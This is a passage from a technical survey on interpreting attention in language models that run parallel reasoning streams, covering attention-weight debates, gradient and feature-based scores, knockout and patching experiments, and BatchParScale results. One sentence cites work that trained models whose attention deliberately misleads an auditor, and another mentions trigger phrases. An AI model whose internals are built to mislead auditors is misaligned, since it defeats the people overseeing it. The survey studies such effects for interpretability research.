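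They then shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded how much the prediction changed. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive with either set. Shuffling that review's weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

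Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights often changed the result considerably, probably because a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis. A lemma from another stream could be similarly decisive, so a test on average text might miss the cases where attention between streams matters most.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed attention weights from trained classifiers and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but in most cases neither changed the decision. They then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and did the same in an order based on gradients. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed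 fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. The model learned these weights together with its other parameters, so anyone proposing alternative weights should show that a trained model can produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that the search for alternative weights had a lot of freedom. A two-class classifier outputs a single number, and the average film review had 179 tokens. Keeping that number fixed and the weights summing to 1 imposes two conditions on 179 weights, which leaves 177 directions free.

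Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the conclusion depends on what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace expected a heat map to account for the prediction in a way that a very different map could not. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention can provide one explanation among several, because the model did use those weights even if others would have led to the same answer. Serrano and Smith asked only that the weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. A heat map of attention between parallel streams might show one route by which a result reached stream A, even if A could have found the result without it.

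Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model to keep the original predictions while using different attention weights, and found alternative weights that were less extreme. They used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processed words separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. This suggests that the original weights picked out words that are informative in themselves. But on a task about types of anaemia, the network did about equally well with the alternative weights (0.932) and the originals (0.931).

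Wiegreffe and Pinter also fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. On two news tasks, F1 scores barely fell, from 0.964 and 0.942 with learned weights to 0.960 and 0.934. They concluded that such tasks can't settle the dispute, because the model doesn't need attention to solve them. This is a sensible first check for parallel streams too. If a model does just as well when every stream spreads its cross-stream attention evenly, the pattern in a heat map explains little of its performance.

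Later papers disagree about how strict the trained alternative should be. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that requiring a model to reproduce the original predictions, including the mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention and makes alternatives harder to find. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and sentence inference and failed to get different weights. But *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) deliberately trained models whose real attention weights could mislead an auditor.

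These results come from small classifiers, most of them recurrent, in which the attention layer fed almost directly into the decision. A large language model has hundreds of heads over many layers and chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Serrano and Smith warned that their test might not carry over to such large output spaces, where almost any change could alter the result.

One experiment on a large language model meets Wiegreffe and Pinter's requirement that the model compute the altered weights itself. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found some heads that attended from "yellow" to "banana" when the colour matched the object, and others that did so when it did not. They then changed only the queries of these heads, weakening a component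 that represented yellow and strengthening one that represented red. The first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

A query affects where a head attends but not the information at those positions, so the change in attention must have caused the change in the answer. This is good evidence that attention patterns can control what a large model writes. It doesn't show that every large attention weight matters, because Kamath and colleagues chose heads that were already likely to be important for this question.

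### Weighting attention by vector length

To account for short vectors, Kobayashi and colleagues replace the weight $\alpha$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert\alpha f(x)\rVert$. In the three-token example from the first section, the weighted vectors have lengths of 0.67 for the prompt, 0.98 for stream B and 0.25 for A's own token, if we ignore the output matrix. Stream B's share rises from 24% of the attention weight to 52% of the total length.

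Translation offers an independent check, because people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model and extracted word pairs from its attention. The pairs extracted using weighted lengths matched the human-marked pairs better than those extracted using the attention weights alone.

This measure ignores the direction of vectors, so it doesn't detect cancellation. The tokens from B and C that cancelled each other would each score 1.2, while A's own token would score 0.4. The measure also doesn't detect when vectors coincide. If A and B both have the vector (3, 4), a weight of 0.9 gives B a score of 4.5, even though swapping A's and B's weights would not change the output.

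A small vector can also matter a great deal. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Dong and colleagues divided the length of each Bridge block's output by the length of the residual stream. They compared the results with those from a model that had ordinary feed-forward blocks of the same size in the same places. The ratio was lower for the Bridge blocks, but the Bridge model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 39.4%, compared with 36.7% for the other model. A short vector that changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks can have more effect than a long one that later layers don't use.

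The length of a Bridge update doesn't isolate what a stream receives from the others either. When only one stream is running, its attention weight on itself is 1, and the block still adds a vector. So with several streams, part of every update is information the reading stream already had.

### Weighting attention by gradients

A gradient measures how much a small change in one number would change another. Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient therefore brings in what happens after the head has written its output. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, apply this to long chains of reasoning. For a later token $t$ and an earlier token $k$, their score in each layer is

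$$I_{t\leftarrow k}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|A^{h}_{t,k}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial A^{h}_{t,k}}\right|$$

$A^h_{t,k}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $H$ is the number of heads, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss, which is low when the model gave the token it wrote at $t$ a high probability. Xu and colleagues rescale each token's scores to sum to 1, then average them over all pairs of tokens in two reasoning steps. For parallel streams, the steps could be whole streams or their paragraphs.

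In several reasoning models, the maps for incorrect solutions showed early layers focusing on the current step at the expense of the question. In the deeper layers, the final summary also lost its connection to earlier reasoning sooner than in correct solutions.

The gradient with respect to one weight is $g\cdot v_k$, where $g$ describes how the loss responds to the head's output and $v_k$ is the vector at position $k$. Longer vectors count for more, but only if they point in a direction that affects the loss. The table applies the scores to the three cases from the start of this section, assuming that $g$ is (0, 1) and that B's line break has the vector (0, 0.05).

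| Case | Attention weight on peers | Weighted length | Gradient score, absolute | Gradient score, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short vector in B | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B and C cancel | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| A and B coincide | 0.9 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Keeping the sign of the scores would reveal the cancellation. Xu and colleagues take absolute values because they want to measure the strength of an influence regardless of its direction, and they leave signed scores to future work.

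None of the scores detects coinciding vectors, because this gradient treats each attention weight as if it could change alone. In reality, a higher weight on B means a lower weight elsewhere. One could instead take the gradient with respect to $z_k$, the score that enters the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k}=a_k\;g\cdot(v_k-y)$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention weight and $y$ is the head's output. If all the vectors $v_k$ are the same, $v_k-y$ is zero and so is the gradient. This version measures the effect of moving attention to or from B, while the one in the table comes closer to measuring the effect of changing B's content.

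Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes. If a peer's lemma has made the model 99.9% sure of the next token, a slight change in attention hardly affects the loss, and the gradients are close to zero. Xu and colleagues' rescaling then turns these gradients into shares that sum to 1, so the token counts as much as any other. Averaging over steps can also hide short exchanges, as it does with attention mass.

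The score for token $t$ uses only the attention weights at $t$, which is a more serious limitation for parallel streams. Like direct attention mass, the score misses when A later uses a lemma it has already stored at its own positions.

Xu and colleagues used their maps to design an intervention that improved accuracy in mathematics, science and programming. In the early layers, it keeps attention to earlier text from falling below a minimum. In the deep layers, it carries an average of the previous step's value vectors into the next step. The gains suggest that the models were losing useful information from earlier steps. But they don't show that the gradient scores measure influence correctly, because the early-layer part uses ordinary attention weights to decide when to intervene, and the deep-layer part adds the averaged vectors directly.

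### Finding out why a head attends

Weighted lengths and gradients take the attention pattern as given. So does *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model's computation as a graph of features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that researchers can often match to a concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". *Circuit Tracing* freezes the attention weights to keep the links between features simple, so its graphs show what information moves between positions but not why an attention head moved it.

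Kamath and colleagues fill this gap. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a vector down into a few active features, on both the reading position and the position it reads. The attention score before the softmax is

$$s=x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the vectors at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of features, plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoders failed to capture.

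Suppose two heads in stream A each give B's lemma a score of 4. In the first head, 3.5 of that comes from "needs a divisor" in A matching "states a divisibility result" in B. In the second, 3.5 comes from a general tendency to attend to numbers. If the heads' other scores are the same, a heat map shows equal weights for both, but only the first head is responding to the mathematical content.

To connect the pattern to its effect, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to a link between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$:

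$$a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^{\top}O_hV_hv_s\right)\cdot\text{attention}_h(p_s,p_t)$$

Here $a$ is a feature's strength, $v$ is its direction, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the positions of the two features. $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices. Unlike a weighted length, this number depends on whether the head writes in the direction of the target feature, and it can be negative.

Kamath and colleagues tried the method on a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The older graph showed only that the model had copied the name from its earlier position. The new analysis showed that the heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the earlier "Sally", only for computing these heads' attention,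 the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunt names instead.

This kind of analysis could help explain the slanted stripes that Gu and colleagues found when Qwen3-14B reread its earlier solutions. If the stripes depended mainly on features for repeated wording, they could be a by-product of the texts being similar. If they depended on features for a particular result or method, that would support the view that the model takes its ideas from the earlier solutions.

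Even so, the breakdown explains a score and not the final weight, which also depends on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for the important competitors by hand. A head may also look unimportant only because other heads compensate for it. In the Aunt Sally experiment, they had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest.

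The features are incomplete. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a request with scrambled spelling, the features left almost everything on the scrambled words unexplained. Their predictions of how changing a feature would affect later layers were reasonably good a few layers on but much worse beyond that. Kamath and colleagues' examples are short single texts, and autoencoders trained on ordinary text might explain less of what a stream computes while it reads other streams.

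The vectors that the autoencoders break down don't include rotary encoding's effect on the attention scores. So if a stream in Group Think attends more to one peer than to another only because of their stream numbers, no feature will explain the difference.

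## How can one test whether a model uses what it reads from another stream?

Attention weights, gates and gradients all describe a run that has already finished. To find out whether stream A depended on what it read from stream B, an experimenter has to change the link between them, or the content B supplies, and run the model again. Most such experiments test the claim of dependence, but they can also test the claim about writing if the experimenter measures how much A's residual stream changes.

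### Cutting the link

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They gave two language models prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and masked every head so that the last position could not attend to the subject's tokens. They did this in a window of neighbouring layers, nine of 48 in one model and five of 28 in the other. The probability of the right answer fell by up to 60% when the window was in the middle to upper layers.

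Blocking attention from stream A to all its peers, in every head and layer, tests whether A depends on having peers at all. The effect should be measured broadly, with prediction loss on a recorded text or final accuracy, for example. Blocking A's attention to stream B alone tests whether A depends on B. If B mattered for only one step, average loss will hardly change, so a better measure is the probability A assigns to a fact that only B has written.

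The first test should block attention between the streams in all layers, because blocking only a few layers can miss the exchange. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, blocks several consecutive layers at a time because information can bypass a single blocked layer through the residual connections. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), blocking attention to a trigger phrase in only the late layers had no effect, because the model had already read the trigger by then.

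A block on stream B has to start before stream A reads the lemma. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) notes that its knockout leaves the keys and values from before the intervention in place, so a later block would not remove what A has already read. Another stream, C, can also pass the lemma on to A, so isolating A from B's content means blocking B for every stream.

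### Where the lost weight goes

Different ways of removing B from an attention head give different results. The table applies them to the three-token example from the first section, where the head originally gives B a weight of 0.24.

| Intervention | Weights on prompt, B and A | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (0.85, 1.16) |
| Mask B before the softmax | 0.88, 0, 0.12 | (1.12, 0.24) |
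| Set B's weight to zero after the softmax | 0.67, 0, 0.09 | (0.85, 0.18) |
| Set B's key and value to zero | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | (1.00, 0.21) |
| Spread the attention evenly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| Keep the weights, replace B's value with (1, 1) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | (1.09, 0.42) |

Zeroing the weight after the softmax avoids the redistribution that masking causes, but the remaining weights add up to only 0.76 and the output shrinks. "Language-Switching Triggers" includes a version that zeroes entries in the key-value cache. A key of zeros gives a score of 0, and since $e^0$ is 1, B still receives 11% of the attention but contributes nothing.

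*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces a head's weights with an even spread over all visible positions. The weights still add up to 1, but B's content still contributes, and in the example its share rises. This tests whether it matters where the head attends, but gives little evidence about whether A needs B. Replacing B's value with a typical one, here (1, 1), changes only what B supplies and keeps every weight the same.

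Since each method has a side effect, the effect of blocking B should be compared with that of a control. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks the connection between an item and its associated identity, and as a control blocks the connection between the item and an unrelated identity. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers as its control. For parallel streams, a good control is to block other tokens of B that receive about as much attention as the lemma.

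### Setting a gate to zero or to its average

Setting a gate to zero tests whether A depends on the link at that layer. In LACE this removes only the link, but in BatchParScale it also removes what a position reads from its own stream.

Setting the gate to its average over many texts keeps the path open and removes only the differences between tokens. If the loss rises when the gate is set to zero but not when it is set to its average, the model uses the path, but it doesn't matter when the gate opens, so a plot of gate values by token explains little. A free scalar gate has the same value at every token, so only the test at zero applies to it.

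Loss on a recorded text suits both tests because it can show changes at individual tokens. A control with random tokens is essential here, as it was in Frey and colleagues' experiment.

### Replacing the peer

Instead of closing the link, one can leave it open and put something else in B's place. The three usual substitutes differ in how much of B they preserve:

- Random tokens keep only the number of positions.
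- A stream about another problem adds fluent reasoning, with the full stops and line breaks that often act as sinks, but no relevant content.
- An independent stream about the same problem has relevant content, but it has never read A or reacted to it.

If stream A does better with the real stream B than with a stream about another problem, A depends on B's content. If A does equally well with an independent stream on the same problem, the content matters but the live exchange adds nothing. Replacing B with random tokens is the weakest test, because the noise may hurt A even if the real B never helped. This test therefore also needs a condition in which A runs without a peer.

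Loss on a recorded text is enough to compare stream B with random or unrelated streams. Comparing B with an independent stream calls for measuring final accuracy in free generation, because two streams can adjust to each other only over many steps. The substitute stream should match B in length, position and stream number.

The experimenter also has to decide whether to freeze the peer stream, B. If A reads from a recorded cache of B, A's reactions can't change B, and the test measures only B's effect on A. If B keeps generating, it may read A's altered text and respond to it, so the measured effect also includes how those responses affect A.

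### Patching in a different fact

Activation patching tests whether stream A depends on a particular piece of content. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure, in which an experimenter runs the model on two inputs that differ in a key fact, replaces internal states in one run with the corresponding states from the other, and checks which answer the model gives.

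A natural second input for testing the lemma is $n^7-n$, which is always a multiple of 7 and whose largest guaranteed divisor is 42. A stream working on that problem would correctly derive the 7. The experimenter copies that stream's keys and values for the lemma into B's part of the cache while A continues with $n^5-n$. As in the first section, an answer of 42 shows that A used the lemma.

A suitable outcome is the logit difference, which here is the log probability of 42 minus the log probability of 30. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability because adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still, since it doesn't change until the top answer does. But the logit difference can also rise because a patch has damaged the model and made 30 less likely, so researchers should also report the two probabilities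 separately.

The direction of patching matters when several sources are involved. Copying a changed state into an intact run (noising) tests whether the original state was necessary, while copying an intact state into a changed run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. If B and C have both written the lemma, changing B alone may have no effect, because C still supplies it. Restoring B's copy in a run without the lemma would show that B can supply it. Denoising can miss B's contribution when A needs both its own factor of 6 and B's factor of 5. In a run that lacks both, restoring B's factor alone doesn't produce 30, but removing either factor from an intact run breaks the answer.

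Researchers have run similar tests on single chains of reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a hint at the start of a model's reasoning and leaves the question unchanged, so a change in the answer has to come from the hint. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step with a contradictory one and regenerates everything after it. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) moves a whole sequence of internal reasoning vectors from one problem to another and finds that the second problem's answer often shifts towards the first's.

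A model might still copy a word without following the reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises this problem for navigation models, which could copy "turn right" from an inserted passage. For the lemma, B could instead write that $n^5$ and $n$ always end in the same digit. This implies that $n^5 - n$ is divisible by 10, which together with A's 6 gives divisibility by 30, but the sentence doesn't contain a factor of 5 to copy.

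### Damage from unfamiliar states

An ablation can lower accuracy just because the model has never encountered anything like the altered state. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that setting the outputs of components in Llama-2 7B to zero disrupted the model's computation, so they replaced them with average outputs instead.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of changing a prompt about a landmark: adding random noise to the landmark's vectors, and replacing its name with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In a test of where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacing the name did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, so they recommend swapping names, which is the same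 kind of change as replacing B's 5 with a 7.

Whether a model is less familiar with the linked or the unlinked condition depends on how it was trained. A model trained with four linked streams may never have run without links. The models in *Hogwild! Inference* were trained on single texts, so the linked condition is the unusual one for them. Training a separate model without links avoids this problem, but it tests whether links help this kind of model, not whether the original model uses its links.

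Comparing an edit with a random one of the same size helps to separate a specific effect from general damage to the model. *VERS* (2026) studied points in a model's reasoning where 96.5% of continuations began the next paragraph with doubt. It edited the model's internal state at those points to suppress that doubt, and compared each edit with a random vector of the same length. At higher strengths the random vectors also suppressed the doubt, so the test only worked with small edits.

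Another check is whether unrelated abilities survive when a component is removed. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, removed the attention heads that their patching tests had linked to logical deduction. Performance fell sharply on logic benchmarks but only slightly on a general knowledge test.

### Self-repair

Although damage makes a link look more important than it is, compensation elsewhere in the model can make it look less important. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that work as finding about 70% compensation, which would leave about 30% of the original effect visible. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair on ordinary text in models of various sizes and families,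 though it was never complete.

In an example from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name, which three attention heads normally help to write. The right name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

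*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that, in four models that judged statements true or false, many components already opposed the main signal in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removed the opposition. This linear relation held for 68 of the 81 components tested. The paper argues that nothing needs to switch on when the signal is removed.

A single ablation can't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose, for example, that the lemma adds 2.0 to the logit difference between 30 and 6.

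| | Lemma present | Lemma removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later component always subtracts 70% of the signal | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A backup adds 1.4 only when the lemma is missing | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

With the opposing component, the lemma's overall influence really is small. With the backup, A normally gets the factor from B but can produce its answer without it. Swapping the 5 for a 7 can distinguish the two cases, because the backup stays inactive as long as there is a lemma to read, so A's answer follows the false lemma.

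Parallel streams also provide backups, since stream C may hold the same lemma as B, or A may be able to derive it. Gong and colleagues address this problem in attention heads by comparing a component's effect before and after removing another, and the same method works for peer streams. Suppose the probability of 30 is 0.90 with both peers, 0.86 without B, 0.87 without C and 0.30 without either. Blocking C lowers the probability by 0.03 when B is available and by 0.56 when B is blocked. Testing only one peer at a time would have made both seem unimportant.

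### Fixed text and free generation

Experimenters can score an intervention on a fixed text or on sampled responses. With a fixed text, they feed the model a recorded continuation and compare its next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses this method because sampled responses vary so much that the effect of an intervention is hard to isolate.

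Measuring loss on a fixed text can understate how much A uses B. If A's recorded text already says "and it is divisible by 5", later tokens can take the 5 from there, and blocking B has no effect on them. Averaging also dilutes any effect that remains. If blocking B raises the loss by 3 nats at the one token where A takes up the lemma, the average over 300 tokens rises by only 0.01 nats.

Small effects can also build up. If an intervention has only a 1% chance of changing the sampled token at each step, a 300-token text has about a 5% chance of staying the same. Any tiny disturbance will eventually change the text, so a changed text is weak evidence that the model uses the other stream. The test should check whether the intervention changes the answers more than they vary between repeated runs of the intact model.

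Testing whether a sentence changes the final answer takes many runs. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares the final answers of 100 continuations that contain a given sentence with those of continuations that contain a sentence of different meaning. With 100 runs per condition and accuracy near 50%, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an effect below about 14 points could easily be chance. *Thought Anchors* also suppresses attention to one sentence and measures the effect on the tokens of each later sentence. This second method uses fixed text and shows where an effect begins, so it complements free generation, which shows whether the effect reaches the answer.

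### Agreement without exchange

Streams that share a prompt often agree without any exchange, and it is easy to underestimate how often. Suppose each stream finds the key lemma 95% of the time on half of all problems and 5% of the time on the other half. Two unconnected streams will then both find it or both miss it in about 90% of cases, because the same problems are easy for both. An estimate based only on each stream's overall success rate of 50% would put their agreement at 50%.

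The right comparison is between stream A's agreement with stream B and A's agreement with an independent stream on the same problem. Higher agreement with B suggests an exchange but doesn't show its direction. An exchange can also lower agreement.

Giving the streams different information avoids the confound. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues hide a randomly generated access code in one stream and ask the others for it, so the model can't get the answer from the prompt or its training. In some tests, they also put the evidence and the question into one ordinary sequence. If the model fails there too, its failure across streams isn't evidence of a problem with the link between them.

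Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained some of their models on copies of one text with different words masked in each. This creates another shortcut, because a stream can look at the same position in another copy without searching for matching content. They suggest shifting the copies by a few tokens, or making them disagree and checking which copy the prediction follows.

Planted codes show whether a link can carry a fact, but not whether streams with the same prompt rely on each other in ordinary reasoning. Testing that requires intervening on facts the streams found themselves.

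### A protocol for the lemma

A test that combines these precautions needs a few hundred problems like the one about $n^5-n$, in which two streams can each find part of the answer. For each problem, the experimenter stops the model when A has found its part (the 6 in that example) and B has just written its lemma, but before A can read the lemma. The experimenter should choose this moment from what the streams have written, without looking at A's final answer. If the experimenter kept only runs that reached the correct answer (30 in the example), some would have succeeded by luck, and accuracy would fall on a second attempt even with nothing changed.

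The experimenter then freezes B's cache and removes the other streams. In every condition, A continues 100 times from the same point. The experimenter counts how often A answers 6, 30 and 42, and records the probabilities of these answers on a fixed text. The table gives the most common answer for five possible patterns.

| Condition | A uses the lemma | A uses it but has a backup | A finds the 5 alone | A doesn't take up the lemma | Blocking causes damage |
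|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma intact | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Lemma blocked | 6 | 30 | 30 | 6 | Errors |
| Other tokens of B blocked | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6 | Errors |
| Neutral sentence in place of the lemma | 6 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Lemma says 7 | 42 | 42 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Lemma says 7 and is blocked | 6 | 30 | 30 | 6 | Errors |
| Lemma in A's own text | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the second pattern, blocking the lemma changes nothing, so the knockout alone would not show that A reads it, but the false lemma does.

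The third pattern is less conclusive than it looks. A might read the false lemma, try $n=2$, get 30, and reject the lemma because 30 is not a multiple of 7. If so, A's text may show the check, or the probability of 42 may rise briefly after the lemma. Repeating the test with a fact that A can't verify, such as a random code, would help settle this.

The fourth pattern is evidence against the link only because A answers 30 when the lemma is in its own text. If A answered 6 even then, it would be unable to combine the two factors, wherever it read them. If A answers 42 when the false lemma is blocked, information is getting past the block.

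Real results will mix these patterns. Suppose 35 of 100 continuations answer 42 when the lemma gives 7, and 2 do so when the false lemma is blocked. Then about a third of the continuations followed B, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

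## What happened when scores were compared with the effect of cutting the link?

The papers on BatchParScale, Bridge and LACE all report how strongly the streams are connected. The trained BatchParScale and Bridge models were also tested with the streams disconnected, so we can compare their scores with the link's effect. LACE has the most detailed plots but no such test.

### BatchParScale: communication at masked words

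Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained several BatchParScale language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models are about the size of GPT-2 and process four or eight streams at once. In the most informative runs, every stream contains the same story, but each copy has a different 30% of its tokens masked. With four streams, a token masked in one copy is visible in at least one of the other three about 97% of the time ($1-0.3^3$), so information from the other streams is clearly useful.

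The router responded strongly to the masks. In layer 1 of the four-stream model (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0), 98% of the communication positions were masked tokens, and in layer 2 all of them were. Layer 1 selected about 31% of the masked tokens and 0.3% of the others. That 31% is close to the maximum, because a 128-token story has about 38 masked tokens and the router can select only 12 positions.

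The attention weights differed less. In layer 1, masked communication positions put 0.34 of their attention on peers, and unmasked ones put 0.24. An even spread would put about 0.22 on peers, so only the masked positions clearly exceeded it. The value for unmasked positions is also less certain because it comes from only 2% of the selected positions.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues then measured how often each model predicted the masked tokens correctly, with the link enabled and disabled. With the link enabled, all four models reached about 50% accuracy. Disabling it lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points in the two models with a router, and the drop was largest with eight streams. Accuracy hardly fell in the two models with fixed communication positions. The router concentrated on masked tokens, and predictions of those tokens got worse without the link, so the scores and the intervention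 broadly agree in the router models.

The fixed-position models complicate this result, because they reached about 50% with or without the link. The router models seem to depend on the link for something that the fixed-position models do within a single stream. This dependence evidently brought little benefit, since the router models' overall prediction loss was only slightly lower, at 1.470 with four streams and 1.453 with eight, compared with 1.485 and 1.476 for the fixed-position models.

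Training without masks gave similar results. An ordinary single-stream model had a loss of 1.711. ParScale, an earlier design that runs several versions of the same text in isolation and merges them at the end, reached 1.023 with four streams. The BatchParScale models reached between 1.008 and 1.014. Almost all of the improvement over the single-stream model was therefore possible without the streams exchanging information before the end.

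### Swapping the peers

Every peer in the masked-copy runs contains the same story, so those runs don't show whether the router model distinguishes useful peers from useless ones. To test this, Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues kept four streams in each batch but let two of them contain a different story or random tokens. They averaged the results over 100 batches and measured the loss on masked tokens only.

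| Reader | Its three peers | Loss, link off | Loss, link on | Change | Attention to unrelated streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | Three copies | 3.327 | 2.517 | −0.811 | |
| Story 1 | One copy, two of story 2 | 3.311 | 2.557 | −0.754 | 0.27 |
| Story 1 | One copy, two random | 3.319 | 2.507 | −0.812 | 0.27 |
| Story 2 | Three copies | 3.444 | 2.743 | −0.700 | |
| Story 2 | One copy, two of story 1 | 3.487 | 2.711 | −0.777 | 0.25 |
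| Story 2 | One copy, two random | 3.462 | 2.695 | −0.766 | 0.27 |
| Random | One random, two of story 1 | 12.739 | 12.917 | +0.178 | 0.23 |
| Random | One random, two of story 2 | 12.704 | 12.863 | +0.158 | 0.22 |

The last column shows the reader's total attention to the two unrelated streams. It counts only attention to communication positions, so an even spread over the four streams would give 0.5.

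A reader of story 1 gives the same share of its attention to two streams of story 2 as to two streams of random tokens. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues conclude that the model can ignore unrelated streams but doesn't distinguish an informative story from noise.

That conclusion assumes that another story is more informative than noise, and the losses don't support this. With the link on, a reader of story 1 has a loss of 2.557 when the unrelated streams contain story 2 and 2.507 when they are random. For a reader of story 2, the losses are 2.711 and 2.695. Both readers do slightly worse with the other story than with noise, although differences this small could be chance. Another children's story shares vocabulary and style with the reader's own, but the model already learned that vocabulary and style in training. The model may give the two kinds of stream equal attention because neither is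 useful.

The claim that the model ignores unrelated streams is also uncertain. In the row with two copies of each story, a reader of story 1 gives about 0.37 to each stream that contains story 1 and 0.13 to each that contains story 2. These values are averages over both readers of story 1, so, as with the invented matrix of four readers, they could arise even if each reader favoured only its own positions. For the same reason, the batches with four copies, in which every stream gets about 0.25, can't resolve the uncertainty.

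The switch also cuts the link to all peers at once. The drop of 0.75 in the second row combines the effects of one copy and two unrelated streams, so we can't compare it with the 0.27 of attention that the unrelated streams received. Comparing rows helps a little, because the copy stays and only the other two peers change. Two further copies of story 1 did no better than two random streams (2.517 against 2.507).

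The experiment has no condition in which all three peers are unrelated to the reader, so we can't be sure that even the one remaining copy matters. In every comparison, the loss with the link on hardly changes when the peers change, and the router model always had a link in training. Some of the improvement of about 0.8 could therefore come from avoiding the damage that cutting the link causes, rather than from information in the copy. Testing a story with three random peers would separate these explanations. If its loss stayed near 2.5, the copy's content would not explain the improvement.

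The link slightly harms random readers. Their losses are above 12.7, worse than the 10.8 from a uniform guess over the model's 50,257 tokens, because the model confidently predicts story words. It is unclear whether the two random streams in a batch are copies of each other. If they are, a model that could copy missing tokens between streams should have had a much lower loss with the link on. Either way, random readers attend to the stories about as much as the stories attend to them, but enabling the link raises the random readers' losses and lowers the stories' losses.

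### Reading by position

The router's choices make direct copying unlikely in the early layers. Suppose token 40 is masked in one stream and visible in a peer. Position 40 in the masked stream can read the peer's communication positions only up to position 40. It can get the missing word only if the peer's position 40 is a communication position. In layers 1 and 2, almost every communication position is masked, so the visible word is almost never available. A masked position can still collect the context that the peer's masked positions have gathered from earlier words. In layer 0, the router selects no masked tokens, so masked positions can't read peers.

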